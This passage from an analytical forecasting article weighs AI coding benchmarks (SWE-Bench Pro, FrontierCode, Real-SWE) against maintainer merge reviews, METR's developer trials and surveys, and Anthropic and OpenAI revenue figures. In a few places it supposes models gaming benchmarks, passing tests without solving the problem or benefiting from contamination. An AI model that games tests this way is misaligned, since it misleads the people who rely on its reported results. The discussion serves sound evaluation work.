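| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

Each drop has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the one for Opus 4.6 could be due to chance, but the others probably aren't. The ranking also changes, with GPT-5.4 second on the public tasks and last of the four on the private ones.

Some of the much larger drops between Scale's two leaderboards are misleading. GPT-5 now scores 41.8% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, a drop of 27 points. At release, the drop was only 8 points. The public score has since risen by almost 19 points, presumably because Scale retested the model under different settings, but the private score is still the one from release. Forecasters should check that both scores come from the same conditions before they interpret a gap.

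Even a fair comparison doesn't show why scores fall. Scale Labs takes the drop as a sign that private code measures more realistically how well models generalize, but startups' code may instead be harder to work with than the open-source projects in the public set. Lookups could also have contributed, since the newer runs used the scaffold in which the March report found the problem, and Scale hasn't said whether those runs included the repair.

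Comparing scores on the public and held-out tasks would be much more informative, since both sets come from the same kind of open-source project. With 731 tasks in one set and 858 in the other, a gap of about five points would rule out chance. Scale built the held-out set partly for such checks, but it doesn't put the results on its leaderboards. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* also has public and private halves, but each has only 50 tasks. For models that score around 40%, the gap would have to reach about 19 points, so this split could reveal only very heavy gaming.

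### Why hidden tasks still saturate

Akhtar and colleagues sensibly advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone, but their own comparison is weak support for this advice because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. If privacy made no difference, there would still be a 6.5% chance that none of the four were among the 29 saturated benchmarks. Even that result, the best possible for secrecy, would therefore have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Their comparison used the saturation index, which carries somewhat more information than a count of saturated benchmarks, but four private benchmarks are too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy.

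Pro's score history is better evidence for coding. Over about a year in Scale's own tests, the best public score rose 38 points, from 23.3% to 61.5%, and the best private score rose 34 points, from 17.8% to 51.5%. Scores on tasks that developers couldn't see therefore rose almost as fast as scores on the public ones, though changes in the scaffold probably contributed to both increases.

This makes sense because secrecy blocks only the gains that don't come from better coding. If the owner of FixScore hides all 400 tasks and none leak, models that get better at fixing bugs will still pass more of them every year, until they pass nearly all the sound ones. Training for the format can also raise the score if the hidden tasks resemble public ones, as Pro's do.

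Renewal has the same limitation. If the owner replaces 400 tasks with new ones of the same difficulty, a model that passed 95% of the old tasks will pass about 95% of the new ones. LiveBench covers several subjects and replaces its questions regularly, yet its top five models scored within 1.1 points of one another and its saturation index was 0.99. Counting all 1,000 of its questions would lower the index only to about 0.70, whereas the same change took LiveCodeBench's index almost to zero. LiveBench's top models score around 79%, so Akhtar and colleagues regard it as stagnant rather than finished.

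Keeping tasks secret and replacing them regularly helps a score keep its meaning, but only harder tasks leave room for scores to rise. A benchmark's owner can do both by making each new batch of tasks harder. Scores from different batches then need a common scale before a forecaster can draw a trend through them.

### What secrecy costs

The biggest drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't inspect them. Because OpenAI could read Pro's public tasks, it could estimate that about 30% of them were broken. Scale used the same process to build the private tasks, but nobody outside Scale has published a similar audit of them. If 30% of those are broken too, the highest achievable score is about 70%, and the best private score can rise by less than 20 points instead of the apparent 48.

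The owner may also have an interest in the results. Cognition sells a coding agent and owns a benchmark that ranks coding agents. Having Artificial Analysis run the tests reduces the risk that Cognition will report scores selectively, but Cognition still chose the tasks and wrote the marking rules. Any resulting bias needn't be deliberate, since a company naturally picks tasks like those its customers bring, and its own product is probably good at them.

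Secret tasks also become less secret with use. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the tasks' owner has to send the task and much of the code to that developer, often many times. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the data or train on it, but a forecaster usually can't see the contract or check that the developer follows it.

Private benchmarks also tend to be small because suitable code is hard to get. Specific Labs licensed its tasks from companies with real users, including a financial service and an events app. In one task, the agent has to fix invoices that no longer include tax, on a platform where each business handles tax differently. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) reports results for eight models on ten such tasks, with each model attempting each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 31 successes in 80 attempts (38.8%), and GPT-6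 Astra came second with 27 (33.8%).

If all 80 attempts were independent, the standard error of the top score would be

√(0.388 × 0.612 / 80) = 0.054,

or 5.4 points. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, a model either always solves a given task or never does, so the other seven runs add nothing and the sample is really only ten:

√(0.388 × 0.612 / 10) = 0.154,

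or 15.4 points. The true figure lies between the two, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Running each task 100 times would remove the luck of individual attempts, but not the luck of which ten tasks Specific Labs happened to choose. Guaranteeing a standard error below 3 points at this score would take about 264 tasks, close to the number in Pro's private set.

The models all attempted the same tasks, so the differences between them could be more reliable than their scores. But Fable 5.1 leads Astra by only four successes, and a single task that Fable 5.1 solved six times and Astra solved twice would be enough to produce that lead. Real-SWE is useful evidence that the best models still fail most attempts at this kind of work, but the answer to whether the top score will pass 50% would depend too much on one or two tasks.

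### What to ask before relying on a private benchmark

A benchmark owner should be able to answer these questions without revealing any tasks:

- Did the fixes ever appear in public? If so, the tasks are only partly secret, and the owner should test for memorization.
- What can the agent reach during the test? The owner should remove the later history and restrict network access, or check each successful attempt for copying.
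- Has someone without a stake in the results examined a random sample of the tasks, including some that models pass?
- How many separate tasks are there, and does the margin of error treat the tasks as the sample rather than the attempts?
- Who runs the tests, and will they publish every result? In early November, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 still had no published score on Pro, according to Morph.
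- Which developers have already received the tasks, and on what terms?
- Will the tasks change before the question closes? Scale released a second version of Pro's public set in September, with 642 tasks. Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October and moved to a new version of FrontierCode in November. A question should say what happens if the owner retires the version it names.

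If the owner of a hidden benchmark won't answer the questions about copying, audits and sample size, a public benchmark with known flaws is usually the safer choice, because other people can measure those flaws. The best arrangement is a few hundred hidden tasks and a public sample from the same source. The sample should be large enough for outsiders to audit it and compare its scores with those on the hidden tasks.

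## Pair the benchmark with a measure of real work

Hiding and auditing a benchmark's tasks can make its score a trustworthy count of tests passed, but it can't show whether anyone would want the code. To find out, a forecaster can pair the benchmark with a measure of the same ability in real work, then forecast both results and the gap between them. The gap is worth forecasting separately because gaming and drift both tend to change it.

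The benchmark and the measure of real work should cover the same kind of task. A benchmark of bug fixes pairs well with the share of bug fixes that maintainers would merge. A company's total output also depends on design decisions, hiring and sales, so a gap between it and the benchmark would be hard to explain. The closest match comes from scoring the same patches on both measures.

### Showing AI patches to maintainers

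In March 2026, METR published a comparison of this kind for SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI and 47 by humans. Two of them work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The AI patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models. The oldest was an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

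The study worked like this:

1. METR took each model's patch for each task, along with the result of the automated tests.
2. It counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected.
3. It uploaded the 265 AI patches that had passed to private copies of the projects, restored to their state at the time of the bug. It added a random half of the original human fixes.
4. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They weren't told whether a human or an AI had written it.
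5. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches.

The second step assumes that maintainers would never merge a patch that fails the tests. METR checked this with the other 31 AI patches and found that the tests rejected valid work on one of 27 tasks. With so few tasks, the true share could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit suggests the share is higher still among tasks the best models fail, so the study may slightly understate how much of those models' work is mergeable.

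### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, though the projects had merged all of them years before. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about details, because the maintainers judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable. A model that wrote patches exactly as good as the human ones would therefore get about 68%, and it would be misleading to compare it with 100%. Dividing by the human rate corrects for this. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is

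34% / 68% = 50%.

The human rate comes from 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 55% to 81%. Even if the 34% were exact, the adjusted rate of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

The division also assumes that reviewers are equally strict with both kinds of patch. A maintainer who recognized a fix already in the project might have accepted it more readily, which would make AI look worse. The human patches had also been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, whereas each model had one attempt and no feedback.

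### A gap of 24 points

After the adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 points below the share of tasks that passed the tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. If *P* is the average pass rate and *M* the average unadjusted merge rate, then *P* − *M* = 34.9 and *P* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2, so *M* = 23%, *P* = 58% and the adjusted merge rate is 33%. Measured against the human standard, maintainers would reject about 42% of the patches that pass the tests, which METR describes as roughly half.

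| Patches compared | Maintainers | Gap in points (standard error) | Yearly change in the gap (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 (5.2) | +23.7 (10.5) |
| All three projects | 4 | 24.2 (2.7) | +9.6 (5.5) |
| All three, only models that were the best at release | 4 | 20.6 (3.0) | +4.1 (12.1) |

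Every project has a gap, but its size varies a lot. The pytest gap may be so large because of the code or one strict reviewer, and we can't tell which from the study. The standard error of 2.7 points is calculated with the patches as the sample. With the three projects as the sample, it is nearly 8 points, which is the more relevant figure for conclusions about open-source projects in general.

The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. The overall trend of 9.6 points a year is significant only at the 10% level, and it nearly disappears when METR includes only the models that led at release. In scikit-learn, the gap seems to be narrowing.

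Even if the gap is widening, models may not be getting worse at writing code that people want. Applying the same algebra to the trends shows the pass rate rising by about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted 58% of passing patches, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year, slightly more than it did. A forecaster should extrapolate the ratio of the two rates as well as the difference, because a constant ratio produces a growing gap whenever scores rise.

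Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches add information that neither rate shows. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly moved, but many tasks went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, such as not following the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker in this area than Anthropic's models. An increase in patches rejected only for style may be an early sign that merges are about to rise, since style is probably easier to fix than a wrong solution.

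The gap looks larger when expressed as a time horizon. Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes by the automated tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. METR thinks the direction of this difference is solid but that the data provide almost no evidence about whether the two horizons are growing at different speeds.

Better prompts, or one round of comments from a reviewer, might fix many of the rejected patches, so METR does not claim that AI can't write mergeable code. The study also used only one scaffold, and the maintainers had to work without the automatic checks they normally run on a proposed change. But METR also helped the models by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. All five models are now more than a year old, so the study's method is more useful than its 24-point figure, which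 is a poor estimate for today's best models.

### Building the maintainer's standard into the benchmark

Live review is slow, and somebody has to organize it again for every new model. FrontierCode, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented in *Introducing FrontierCode*, asks maintainers for their judgment once and turns it into rules. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the original 150 tasks for projects that they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Their criteria include several kinds of check:

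- Tests check that the patch solves the problem. For complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the patch, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because it gave a function another name.
- The project's own build and style checks have to succeed.
- The agent's new tests have to fail on the old code. A test that passes before the fix hasn't captured the bug.
- Limits on which files and how many lines the patch may change catch unnecessary edits.
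- A language model judges readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions.

Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning that a maintainer wouldn't merge a patch that failed it, or a weighted mark of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. If readability isn't a blocker and carries 15% of a task's weight, a patch that fails only on readability scores 85%. The reported score is the average over all tasks and five runs. Because a passing patch can earn less than full marks, the share of patches that pass is at least as high as the score, and usually higher.

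One task shows how demanding the blockers can be. The agent has to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place, so the patch fails. It would probably have passed SWE-bench's tests. But a real maintainer could have left a one-line comment and had a corrected patch a minute later.

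Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has more blockers and larger tasks than version 1.1, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes it elsewhere.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
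| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These eight models span 28 points on the new version, compared with 11 on the old one. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The 3.6-point lead over Opus 5.5 is probably too small to be sure of on 132 tasks.

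Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth, more likely because it struggles with larger changes than because it was tuned to the old tasks. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Kimi K3 fell by about as much, probably for the same reason, and SWE-2 kept a lead of about six points over it on both versions.

FrontierCode's main advantage over live review is consistency. Every model faces the same criteria, and the results don't depend on a reviewer's mood. A developer can also test a model within days of finishing it. The standard stays fixed until Cognition releases a new version, so a rise in the score can't come from maintainers becoming more lenient, though it could come from a change in the language model that does some of the marking.

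However, the rules can catch only the problems their writers foresaw, while a maintainer reading a patch may notice others. Lu and colleagues tried to close such gaps by having each task's writer imitate a lazy or dishonest programmer and look for a bad patch that would pass. They report an 81% lower rate of false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, although elsewhere they apply the same figure to marking errors of every kind. A more convincing test would be to show new patches to maintainers who hadn't worked on the criteria and count how often their decisions match the score.

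FrontierCode scores also need a human baseline. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits found mistakes in the originals. The benchmark may therefore be stricter than the maintainers are in practice. Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% would be 65% of the human level if the original human changes averaged 70%, but 48% if they averaged 95%.

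A question about FrontierCode also has to specify the subset of tasks and the metric. When the benchmark came out in June, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* tracks the score on the hardest 100, leaves out the pass rate and lists version 2.0 separately.

### Timing developers with and without AI

A merge rate describes the finished code but not how much human time went into it. In early 2025, the best models could fix roughly half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, yet AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers in a randomized trial by METR. Each developer listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI.

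METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table converts each change in working time into an uplift. If tasks take 18% less time, the uplift is 1 / (1 − 0.18), or 1.22x.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
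| From August 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse.

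For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 20 hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to 2 hours and the other seven to 19 hours. If she submitted all ten, the trial would compare 200 hours with 139 and find an uplift of 1.44x. But she keeps back the three that AI speeds up most, because she would hate to do them by hand, and the uplift on the other seven is only 1.05x. Even perfect randomization of the tasks she submits can't correct for the ones she keeps back, so the trial understates the uplift for her job as a whole.

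METR considered other problems less severe. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. If developers give up mainly on hard tasks, the ones they finish without AI will be too easy, and the trial will understate how much AI helps. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took. Some developers also said they had started choosing tasks that suit AI, which could make the measured gains larger than AI would give on their previous work.

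The returning developers' move from 0.84x to 1.22x is suggestive, but METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of any increase. Forecasters shouldn't extrapolate a trend from the two trials.

### Asking developers instead

Surveys can include people who won't work without AI, because respondents don't have to give it up. From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI had changed the value of what they produced, the median answers were lower, between 1.4x and 2x depending on the wording.

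Speed can rise much more than value when AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose an engineer used to spend 40 hours a week on her main project. She now spends 36 hours on it, working 1.25 times as fast, and 4 hours building dashboards that would have taken 40 hours by hand. In a 40-hour week she does work that would once have taken 85 hours, an apparent speedup of 2.1x. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as three hours of her old project work, the value of her week's work has risen from 40 such hours to 48, or 1.2x. Value is much closer to what forecasters want to know, but it is harder for people to estimate.

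People probably overestimate both. In the early 2025 trial, developers thought AI had reduced the time their work took by roughly 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. People who answered the survey a year later recalled that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, while the trial was running. They were different people doing different work, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

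METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect finished work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, and those who did may well be unusually keen on AI.

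Changes in the answers may still be useful if the bias stays about the same. The median respondent put the gain in value at 2x in March 2026 and expected 2.5x a year later. The survey answers imply that AI's contribution more than tripled in the past year and will grow by only half in the next. Either people expect a sharp slowdown or they misremember 2025. Asking the same people again in 2027, as METR hopes to do, would help show which. METR also recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of a team's work more soberly than its members do.

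### How field measures drift

Field measures aren't a fixed yardstick either, because AI changes the work that they measure.

Review standards can tighten or loosen. Maintainers who receive hundreds of AI patches may lose patience with them. If agents take over most of the later maintenance, people may instead stop caring whether code is easy for humans to read. Dividing the AI acceptance rate by the human rate corrects for changes that affect all patches alike. Suppose maintainers accept 30% of AI patches and 75% of human ones, so the adjusted rate is 40%. If they become stricter with everyone and the rates fall to 24% and 60%, the adjusted rate is still 40%. But if they instead stop minding long-winded code, which is mainly a fault of AI patches, the rates might become 36% and 75%. The adjusted rate would then rise to 48% without any improvement in the models.

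Including some of last year's AI patches in each new review makes it possible to correct for changes in maintainers' standards. If maintainers accept more of those patches than they did last year, a forecaster can use the difference to estimate how much the standard has changed. Fifty old patches would be enough to detect a large change but not a small one.

The comparison group can also disappear. This happened to METR's trial when developers refused to work without AI, and as recent patches written entirely by humans become rare, merge reviews will face a similar problem. METR is considering several new designs for its trials. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept a few days without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding some back, but they would be doing work they didn't choose. Assigning each developer to work either entirely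 with AI or entirely without it would also make them less likely to hold tasks back, but even more people would probably refuse to take part. All of these designs get more expensive as AI improves, because the work done by hand takes longer relative to the work done with AI.

Finally, people learn which jobs to give to AI. Maintainers might merge 50% of a company's AI-written changes one year and 70% the next only because its engineers have stopped giving agents the hard jobs. A fair measure of real work draws its tasks at random from everything that needs doing, before anyone decides whether a person or an AI will do them.

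### A worked paired question

Return to FixScore, the imaginary benchmark of 400 bug fixes. The best public model passes 60% of the tasks. In a blind review, maintainers accept its patches at 36% of the human rate (an adjusted merge rate of 36%), so the gap is 24 points and the ratio is 0.6. A forecaster could ask three things about the best public model a year from now:

- Will it pass at least 80% of FixScore's tasks?
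- Will its adjusted merge rate be at least 48%, in a blind review of its patches for 200 tasks drawn at random?
- How many points will separate the two rates?

The 48% threshold is 0.6 times the 80% threshold, so if the ratio stays the same, both answers will be yes or both will be no. A split suggests that the relationship has changed. If the model passes exactly 80% and the ratio holds, the gap will be 32 points, which is the natural starting point for the third forecast.

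If the forecaster gives a 60% chance to the first threshold and 50% to the second, the chance of both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The forecaster therefore has to give a probability for each combination.

| Outcome | Probability | Example result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both thresholds reached | 42% | 84% pass, 52% merge | 32 points |
| Only the FixScore threshold | 18% | 86% pass, 40% merge | 46 points |
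| Only the merge threshold | 8% | 74% pass, 54% merge | 20 points |
| Neither | 32% | 70% pass, 42% merge | 28 points |

The table also shows how much the forecaster trusts the benchmark. If FixScore reaches 80%, the chance that the merge rate reaches 48% is 42 / 60, or 70%. If it doesn't, the chance is 8 / 40, or 20%. Someone who thought FixScore had become worthless would give 50% in both cases. These conditional chances matter because the benchmark result usually arrives months before anyone finishes a review.

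The review has to be fairly large. Suppose that maintainers accept 75% of 100 human patches, and that the model's unadjusted merge rate is 36% on the 200 tasks. The adjusted rate is then 48%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so a result of 44% or 52% would be hard to distinguish from it. Maintainers don't need to review patches that fail the tests, so they would have to look at about 310 patches, including 50 old ones. This is slightly fewer than in METR's study.

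**If both thresholds are reached**, the models have probably become better at writing code that people want, and FixScore is still a reasonable guide. The forecaster should check the old patches before relying on this, because both thresholds could also be reached if contamination raised the score in the same year that more lenient reviewers raised the merge rate.

If only the FixScore threshold is met, the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches are the best evidence of why. If they say that many passing patches don't solve the problem, the tests are weak or the model has learned to satisfy them, and the forecaster should put much less weight on the score. If they complain mostly about style, the merge rate may rise once someone gives the model better instructions. Reviewers may also have become stricter, in which case they will accept fewer of last year's patches too when they review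 them again.

**If only the merge threshold is met,** FixScore may be close to its ceiling, or the models may have improved mainly in code quality, which FixScore's tests don't measure. In either case, the forecaster should expect more from AI at real companies than the score suggests, unless reviewers have become more willing to accept the old patches.

If neither measure reaches its forecast level, progress was probably slower than the forecaster expected, and two low results are stronger evidence of this than one. But both measures use the same model and scaffold, so a badly configured agent would lower both, as would a company's decision to keep its best model private. Rerunning them with a better scaffold can test for a configuration problem in a few days. If the best model was kept private, the forecast would be too low for work inside AI companies, even if it was right about publicly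 available tools.

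## Use revenue and adoption of coding tools

A merge review takes months and requires willing maintainers, whereas AI companies already know what their customers pay. Revenue has no maximum like a benchmark's 100%, and in 2025 it grew much faster than forecasters expected. Customers who keep paying have also presumably found the tool worth its price, a judgment that no automated test can make. But revenue is price times quantity, and both can change for reasons that have little to do with how well a model writes code.

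### Five measures that people confuse

| Measure | What it mainly tracks | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of a coding product | What customers pay for one company's coding agent | Higher prices, or customers leaving a rival |
| Revenue of a whole AI company | Demand for all of that company's AI | Products unrelated to coding, or a new way of counting sales |
| Number of users | How widely people have taken up the tools | Free access |
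| Share of code written by AI | How much of the typing people have handed over | Extra code that nobody would have written by hand |
| Spending per developer | How much work each developer gives to AI | Higher prices, or agents that waste computing power |

Spending per developer is probably the most useful of these for questions about automation, because it distinguishes people who ask an occasional question from those who hand over most of their work. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports figures from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before listing its shares. In the third quarter, business users who didn't use the coding agent Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. If an engineer costs an employer $15,000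 a month, even this heavy use added at most a tenth to that cost.

However, the measure drifts when prices change. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A developer who spent $1,500 a month would now spend $900 for the same tasks, and would have to give AI 67% more work for spending to stay level.

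User counts are harder to find. The prospectus doesn't give daily or monthly users or the number of paying subscribers. It does count large customers, but Anthropic has changed the definition. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million on an annualized basis. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports more than 1,900 by the end of September, but that figure is based on what customers had spent over the previous twelve months. A company that began spending $200,000 a month in August would meet the February definition but not the later one, so the two figures understate how quickly the number of large customers grew.

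### What Claude Code earns

Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) says Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months. In February 2026, Anthropic said the figure was above $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year.

The AI Futures Project cited this growth as one sign that coding agents had become much more useful. But the number of weekly users had also doubled since January 1, so most of the increase came from more people using Claude Code rather than higher spending per user. The growth is therefore good evidence of rapid adoption, but weaker evidence that developers were handing over a larger part of their jobs.

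Anthropic's total annualized revenue was $14 billion in February, so Claude Code supplied about 18% of it. Claude Code also supplied at least a quarter of the $5 billion that the company had added since the end of 2025. Neither share is much use for estimating Claude Code's revenue today. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a total of $81 billion from a November filing. Claude Code would now earn about $14 billion a year if its share had stayed at 18%, and about $40 billion if its share had grown to half. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* shortly before the prospectus became public called Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth, but still relied on the February figure.

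Product revenue also misses some spending on coding. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, let developers use models from several companies. Suppose a developer pays Cursor $100, and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 of that for using its models. Anthropic's total revenue includes the $60, but Claude Code's doesn't. Adding Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's gives $160, although the developer spent only $100. A forecaster comparing Claude Code with Cursor, Copilot or OpenAI's Codex therefore needs the same measure for each over the same period, and should subtract these payments before adding revenues together.

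### AI's share of code depends on what counts

Companies often announce what share of their code AI writes. *The uncomfortable part of Claude Code's enterprise story* (claudenews, 2026) repeats a claim that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. The post sensibly adds that the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a contribution, and that people may still do much of the prompting, reviewing and cleaning up.

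The definition can matter more than any change in the technology. Suppose a team merges 100 changes in a month, totaling 10,000 lines. Engineers write 20 of the changes by hand (1,000 lines), and AI drafts the other 80 (9,000 lines). Engineers edit 50 of the AI drafts before merging them, rewriting 2,000 lines. Only 40 of the AI drafts carry a label naming the tool.

| Definition | AI's share |
|---|---|
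| Lines that AI drafted | 90% |
| Changes that AI drafted | 80% |
| Lines in the merged code that AI wrote | 70% |
| Changes with a label naming an AI tool | 40% |
| Changes that AI wrote with no human edits | 30% |

All five describe the same month. The label is the easiest to check from outside, because anyone can search public code for it. But such a search misses private code, which is most of what companies write, and code from tools that add no label. The share can also jump when a popular tool starts or stops adding a label by default.

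Unlike revenue, the share of code written by AI has a ceiling. When it reaches 90%, the share that people still write is more informative to track, because a rise in the AI share from 90% to 95% looks small but cuts the human share in half.

A high share of AI-written code also doesn't imply a high coding uplift. Suppose engineers used to spend 40% of their time writing code and the rest on design, review and meetings. If AI does 90% of the writing and using it takes them no extra time, they finish the same work in 64% of the time, an uplift of about 1.6x. There may be no uplift at all if nobody would otherwise have written the code that AI writes.

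### How $70 billion became $50 billion

On September 29, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The higher figure came from an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be if it counted sales the way Anthropic does.

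Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through partners, mostly cloud providers, differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service and the provider keeps $30. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $30 expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, so it would record $70 of revenue if this were one of them. Both methods follow US accounting rules, and the choice between them depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service.

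The way companies count revenue can decide a forecasting question. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion, which put it well ahead of OpenAI's published $50 billion. Counted by Anthropic's method, OpenAI's revenue was about $70 billion, and the two companies were nearly level. Anyone writing a question about which company earns more should therefore specify whether the forecaster will adjust the figures or use them as each company reports them.

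The method matters much less for growth. Cloud providers' marketplaces supplied about 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. If the providers kept a fifth of those sales, counting only Anthropic's share would lower its revenue by about 2% in 2023 and 10% in 2026. Those reductions are small compared with revenue growth of about tenfold a year.

The word "annualized" can create a bigger difference. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its actual revenue for the year was about $4.6 billion, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports. Fast growth explains the gap. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of *g* over a year, the year's total is

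(1 − 1/*g*) / ln *g*

of the annualized figure at the end. For ninefold growth that is about 40%, and the real share was 51%. Companies also define the term differently. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that it usually means recent revenue scaled up to a year, but sometimes recent bookings, which are orders that customers have placed and may not have paid for yet.

### Falling prices, subsidies and scarce computing power

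Suppose a company's coding agent completes 1 million tasks a month at $5 each, and a year later it completes 20 million at $1 each. Use has grown 20-fold, but monthly revenue has grown only 4-fold, from $5 million to $20 million. Revenue would also have grown 4-fold if use had grown 4-fold at the old price, or if both use and price had doubled, so revenue growth alone doesn't show how much more work AI has taken over. If use then grew another 20-fold while the price fell 25-fold, revenue would drop by a fifth even though AI was doing far more work.

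About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based fees, which change directly with prices. A forecaster can correct for price changes if the company publishes a cost per task, but the correction is rough because tasks tend to get larger as models improve.

Subsidies can raise or lower revenue. Free use brings in no revenue, and Anthropic records the computing power for it as a sales and marketing cost. A company can also sell below cost to win customers. If a subscriber pays $200 a month for a service that costs $1,000 to run, the $200 is evidence of what the service is worth to the subscriber, but investors are paying for the rest, and use may collapse when the price rises. Forecasters should look at a company's operating result along with its revenue. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in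 the third. The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, so it isn't much evidence that Anthropic was selling below cost.

Limited computing power is probably a larger distortion at the moment. Anthropic says in the prospectus that customers want more than it can supply. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. When a company sells all the computing capacity it has, its revenue depends on how many chips it can get and what it charges. A much better model might not increase the amount sold until new data centers open.

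### Converting revenue into capability

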